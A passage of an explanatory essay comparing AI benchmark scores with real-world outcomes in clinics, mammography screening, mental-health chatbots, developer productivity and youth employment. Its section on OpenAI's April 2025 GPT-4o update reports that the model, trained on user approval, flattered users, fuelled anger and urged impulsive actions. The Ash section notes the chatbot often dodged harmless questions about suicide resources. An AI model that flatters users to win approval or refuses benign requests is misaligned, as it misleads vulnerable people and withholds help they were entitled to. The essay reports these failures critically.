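The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 4 per cent in the first month and 13 per cent afterwards, although the confidence intervals overlap. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so its benchmark score can't explain the change. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be another reason for its weak result.

A better model might still help. OpenAI reports that scores on HealthBench, its own health benchmark, doubled between GPT-4o and o3. But a higher score helps patients only if clinicians read the advice and it arrives in time. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and practice comes from unstated assumptions such as these, and that no benchmark can settle whether a proxy resembles the real outcome. At Penda, the model did know things clinicians missed, as the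 benchmarks suggested, but patients gained less than the scores implied.

Knowledge tests can also miss the errors that models make most often with real patient records. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) examined 178 failures affecting 148 patients in Britain's National Health Service. Failures to reason about the patient's circumstances outnumbered factual errors by six to one.

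### Finding more cancers and preventing later ones

Breast screening in Sweden is another case where a proxy improved more clearly than the outcome that matters. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to screening with AI. The AI highlighted suspicious areas and selected which mammograms needed only one radiologist.

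The proxy is sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. The more important outcome is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening. These are often more aggressive or advanced than cancers found at screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the interval cancer counts.

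| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.41; confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher).

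Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of screen-detected and interval cancers, so it can rise without any fall in interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group screened without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4 per cent, and more than two-thirds of the improvement would have remained.

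Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case treatment would do more harm than good. Following the same women through later screenings could help distinguish these possibilities. A trial would need more than half a million women in each group to reliably detect a 12 per cent fall in interval cancers.

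The trial's main purpose was to check that AI didn't make screening worse. Gommers and colleagues decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent in interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval was just below that. An earlier analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. The evidence is therefore good enough for a hospital that wants to save radiologists' time without losing much safety, but the trial has established less about preventing advanced cancers than the gain in sensitivity suggests.

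### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' approval is an easy proxy to collect, but relying on it is risky when people turn to a chatbot for support. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

The update used several new training methods, including one that rewarded the model for replies that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

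Before release, the company ran fixed tests of chat performance, personality, and skills such as maths and coding. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. It then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old one. Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

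Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the update "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style but didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had been discussing the risk. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and released the update.

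After release, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The tests understated the problem, and the user trial wrongly favored the model. Training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the trial then checked whether users were pleased. A model can succeed in such a trial by being more helpful or just more flattering. Thumbs-up ratings had the same weakness in Anthropic's study of Claude conversations.

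OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to consider blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even when the quantitative results were good, and planned to let some volunteers try new models earlier. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

It's less clear how much weight testers' hunches should get. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. If they had doubts about half of all updates, blocking every update they doubted would stop many good releases. OpenAI could find out how reliable the hunches are by having testers estimate, before each release, the chance that it will have to withdraw the update.

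### Estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI has also estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed definitions of worrying conversations, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and searched real conversations for matches. In October 2025, the Australian Psychological Society put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. With that many users, OpenAI's percentages would correspond to the following numbers of people.

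| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added together, because one person may show several signs. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since people in distress may turn to it for help.

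Small errors in detection can greatly change estimates of something this rare. Suppose 15 in every 10,000 users show a given sign, and a detector finds all 15 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag about 115 people, about 100 of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges this and warns that its estimates may change substantially. It doesn't publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much to correct the figures.

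In the same post, OpenAI reports how much an update meant to help GPT-5 respond better to people in distress improved its replies, both in difficult test conversations and in ordinary traffic, so the test can be compared with real use. A reply counts as a failure if it doesn't fully meet OpenAI's own standard.

| Area | Failures in the test, before and after | Fall in the test | Estimated fall in real use |
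|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | 80% |

The test correctly predicted the direction of change in all three areas but overstated the improvement in two, perhaps because the update worked best on the kinds of conversation OpenAI had thought to test. The failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the company chose test conversations that were likely to make the model fail.

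OpenAI reports the percentage fall in bad replies in real use, but not how many remain. A 65 per cent fall could leave 35 bad replies a week or 35,000. Its figures also depend on judgements on which experts sometimes disagree. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Trials of ordinary users are unlikely to settle what happens to people in crisis, because they include so few of them. A group that makes up 0.15 per cent of users would account for only about three of the 2,028 daily participants in the month-long trial of friendly chatbots.

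### Deaths and lawsuits

The Australian Psychological Society describes one family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. In October 2025, the television station KTNV referred to a lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a boy's death. A lawsuit alone doesn't establish what caused a death.

Even if the records in such a case showed that a chatbot had encouraged suicide, a single incident couldn't show that the failure rate from the developer's tests was wrong.

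Evaluators could still use the records to choose which situations to test, such as conversations that last for hours. OpenAI has built a test of long, difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and estimates that its newer models remained over 95 per cent reliable in it.

### Audits of real conversations

An audit of real conversations can find failures that nobody thought to test for. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and a fifth has received research funding from the company.

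The team first ran four published benchmarks on Ash and several general-purpose models. In the one covering self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, 6.2 per cent of Ash's replies were potentially harmful, compared with 17 to 52 per cent for six other models. On two others, nearly every model got almost everything right. The fourth measured how directly a model answers questions about suicide, and Ash often avoided even harmless ones. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly 25 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-5.

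For the audit, a language model searched the conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm and flagged 800. Ash's separate safety system had already detected 456 of them, and psychologists read nearly all of the rest. They confirmed a risk in 80 that the safety system had missed. The chatbot itself had given the person a crisis line or similar help in 77 of these, but not in the other three, which were all about self-harm.

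Stamatis and colleagues report this as 3 failures in 800 flagged conversations, or 0.38 per cent. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of these. Leaving those out raises the rate to 0.56 per cent, even if every case the safety system detected was genuine.

The language model could also have missed conversations that involved a risk. To check, clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000 and found six with a risk. The language model had flagged all six, and Ash had offered help in each. The paper concludes that Ash probably fails in fewer than 0.5 per cent of all conversations, but only 1 per cent of the sample involved a risk. By the formula for clean tests, six successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent among people at risk. Ruling out a rate above 5 per cent would take about 60 conversations that involve a risk, or a random sample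 of roughly 6,000.

The benchmarks and the audit measured different things, so comparing them can't show whether the benchmarks overstated or understated Ash's failures in use. The benchmarks tested the model without its separate safety system and mostly checked for harmful or overly direct answers. The audit covered the whole product and counted missing offers of help. Applying a benchmark's definition of harmful content to the 20,000 audited conversations would have allowed a direct comparison. The audit also included only people who had agreed to share their data for research, and it didn't follow up to see whether the help did them any good.

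It did show how people talk about self-harm in unscripted conversations. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours, in which black meant intense thoughts of self-harm and red meant that they were about to act. The safety system missed later messages in this code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources.

A study of more than 300,000 medical interactions, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, suggests that benchmarks understate the danger. These interactions may be the 306,965 tests of an AI care agent in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026). If so, they took place before the agent's release, and clinicians rather than patients talked to it in at least the first stage, so they weren't ordinary use.

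*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* is more hopeful, concluding from its tests that thorough checking before release can ensure safety in healthcare. Several hundred thousand conversations can uncover failures that a few hundred would miss. But clinicians know which symptoms to mention, whereas people in the Oxford trial of medical advice often didn't.

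## Task tests and their bearing on work and jobs

GPT-4o scored high on tests but brought little measurable benefit to patients in Penda's clinics, even though only a clinician stood between the model and the patient. The link between test scores and jobs is less direct, because employers and customers also affect the outcome. But economists have rated most occupations by how much of their work AI could speed up, so they can compare those ratings with employment records.

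### Scoring occupations and pieces of work

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues produced the best-known scores in 2023, using a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. People and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task is directly exposed if the model could do this alone, and indirectly exposed if it would need extra software. The main score, called β, is:

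β = share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share indirectly exposed

If a clerk has ten equally important tasks, of which three are directly exposed and four indirectly, β is 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5, because indirectly exposed tasks count half. A β of 0.5 doesn't mean AI could replace half of all clerks, because a clerk who works faster might get through more work, and because the raters judged what a model could do without having one try the tasks.

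Newer scores use records of what people ask chatbots to do. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to the same list of tasks. It also separates "automative" use, in which Claude does the task, from "augmentative" use, in which Claude helps a person do it. The index covers only one company's products, and a request doesn't show whether the answer was good.

Other tests have models do whole pieces of work. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites GDPval's 2025 result, in which models matched or beat the experts nearly half the time. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, and an AI agent passes if a client would accept its version. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent passed on only 2.5 per cent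 of projects.

Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither figure describes current ones. But the two tests came out within weeks of each other, and a forecast of job losses would have depended heavily on which test it was based on. GDPval gives the model a clear assignment and the files it needs, while the freelance projects were usually longer and often involved design, video or audio.

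### Developers who expected to be faster

Between 2023 and 2024, AI's score on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4 to 71.7 per cent, so programmers should have been among the first to benefit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers of open-source software. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. They expected most of the tasks to take an hour or two. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

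The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent; METR, 2026). After the trial, they still believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. An employer who relies on staff to report how much time AI saves could therefore conclude that it saves time when it actually slows them down.

The benchmarks may still have accurately measured what models could do alone. A benchmark usually passes any code that works, but a maintainer also has to read it and bring it up to the project's standards. These developers also knew their projects well, so they probably had less to gain from AI than a newcomer would.

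METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI (from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

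Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20 per cent. If the developer withholds 20 of those 40 tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be only 12.5 per cent.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task took. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, puts the speed-up at 5 to 25 per cent depending on the context. That estimate depends partly on assumptions that favour AI.

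METR may assign AI use by developer instead of by task. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Such trials get harder to run as the tool improves, because the people who benefit most from it are the least willing to give it up.

### From time saved to jobs

METR (2026) also acknowledges, in a post about a survey of AI use, that it is hard to infer the outcomes people care about from the results of either benchmarks or trials. Estimating the effect on employment requires knowing how many firms adopt AI, what they do with the time it saves, and whether lower prices bring in more work. The example below uses invented figures to take 1,000 translation jobs through those steps.

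| Step | Assumption | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | 1,000 |
| Task score | AI saves 30% of the time on half of the work | 850 |
| Adoption | Firms with only 60% of the jobs use it | 910 |
| Redesign of work | Firms use half of the saved time to cut staff and half to check translations | 955 |
| Prices and demand | Prices fall by 4%, and customers order 8% more | 1,031 |

If customers ordered only 2 per cent more, 974 jobs would remain. The same task score is therefore compatible with either a loss or a gain in jobs. Even if the number of jobs rose, trainees could be worse off if AI takes over the simple translations they used to learn on.

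French firms seem to be at an early stage of this process. A Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms between February and April 2026 found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Only 31 per cent of those users had seen productivity gains, which is about a fifth of all firms of that size. Over the next three years, firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately but don't expect their prices to fall much. If they are right, lower prices won't create many jobs to offset the losses.

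Earlier evidence from France was more encouraging. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that firms' sales and employment rose after they adopted AI. Occupations that other researchers had rated as replaceable by AI also grew, although anyone who took those ratings as a forecast would have expected job losses. Employment grew when firms used AI for IT security but fell when they used it for administrative processes. Firms that adopted AI may have grown partly by taking business from rivals that hadn't, so the result doesn't show that AI raised employment in France as a whole.

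### Young workers in the United States

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared β with payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many US employers. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms and divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

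Older workers had no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent. The gap among younger workers came from weaker hiring, not from more people losing or leaving their jobs, and basic pay hardly changed.

The team describes these results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. To test other explanations, it compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences between them. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

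| Adjustment | Gap in job growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19 to 1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to 3 |

Education explains more of the gap than remote work does, and interest rates explain almost none of it. Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job adverts, found that remote work explained much more than it does here. If graduates' jobs shrank for some reason other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller estimate, which adjusts for education, is better. But AI may do best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

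The pandemic also complicates the comparison. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain, which was roughly gone by November 2022. That reversal doesn't explain the remaining fall of about 17 points.

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the national American Community Survey, with an interval that includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but disagree on education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Even so, the evidence does not support applying the 19 per cent figure to all young Americans.

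Government employment records show a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to ADP's customers. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, used these records to compare combinations of industry and state. In the 20 per cent most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mostly because of weaker hiring.

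### France and Canada

The French evidence is similar for hiring but not for total employment. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported intensive AI use and other firms.

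Fewer hires don't necessarily mean fewer jobs. If 100 people used to leave a firm each year and now only 75 do, the firm can hire 25 fewer people without shrinking. Graduates looking for a first job would still have fewer openings. Comparing total employment could also miss a loss among the young, who may be only a small part of each firm's staff. Remote work is another possible cause, because jobs that people can do from home are also easier to automate, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out.

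Statistics Canada used labour force surveys to compare hiring in the six months before November 2022 with hiring in the six months before August 2026. It separated jobs where AI might replace workers from jobs where it might help them. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that the hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with low exposure, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs where AI was more likely to replace people. The agency found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's economists, pointed to US tariffs, changes in immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic as other influences.

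The Canadian age group may hide an effect like the American one because it includes teenagers. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness in Canada's youth job market was concentrated among teenagers, and Indeed Hiring Lab traces the fall in their employment to shops, hotels and restaurants. AI can do little of that work. A slump in those industries would lower hiring in the low-exposure group and make hiring in exposed jobs look strong by comparison. Statistics Canada could check this by reporting 22- to 25-year-olds separately, if its survey includes enough of them.

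The Bank of Canada used the same survey and found that it had become harder for unemployed people to find work in highly exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones. People lost or left jobs at similar rates in both groups. The Bank's comparison goes back to 2019, so it includes the pandemic. The two Canadian results don't necessarily conflict.

### Early losses from AI, or occupations already in trouble

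The strongest evidence that AI is to blame comes from the American data. The gap for young workers grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. It was also largest in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them (automative use). Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 points less for each standard deviation increase in automative use, but had no clear link with augmentative use. A general slump in office work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, or spare older workers in the same occupations. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that in Sweden, too, young people are losing out in AI-related fields while employment of older workers rises.

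Alternatively, exposure scores may pick out graduate office jobs that were already in trouble. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Frank and others that found exposed jobs deteriorating before ChatGPT. The Swedish study attributes the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weak economy. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) warns that some employers blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons, so employers' own explanations can't settle the matter. The data on automative use are also limited as evidence because they date from 2025 and 2026, when the gap had already opened, and firms that couldn't afford to hire juniors may have turned to AI as a result.

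AI probably explains part of the gap among young Americans in professional and financial jobs, but how much is still unclear. Even if AI explains the whole gap, β poorly predicted who would be affected. Someone who used the scores in 2023 to predict job losses would have been right about 22- to 25-year-olds, who make up less than 10 per cent of the payroll sample, but wrong about workers aged 35 to 49.

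Brynjolfsson and colleagues update their figures every month, so economists could now register forecasts that distinguish the two explanations. If AI is responsible, young people's employment should fall furthest behind in occupations where automative use of AI grows most over the coming year. If graduate jobs are doing badly for other reasons, it should fall behind about equally in occupations with similar shares of graduates, however much they use AI.
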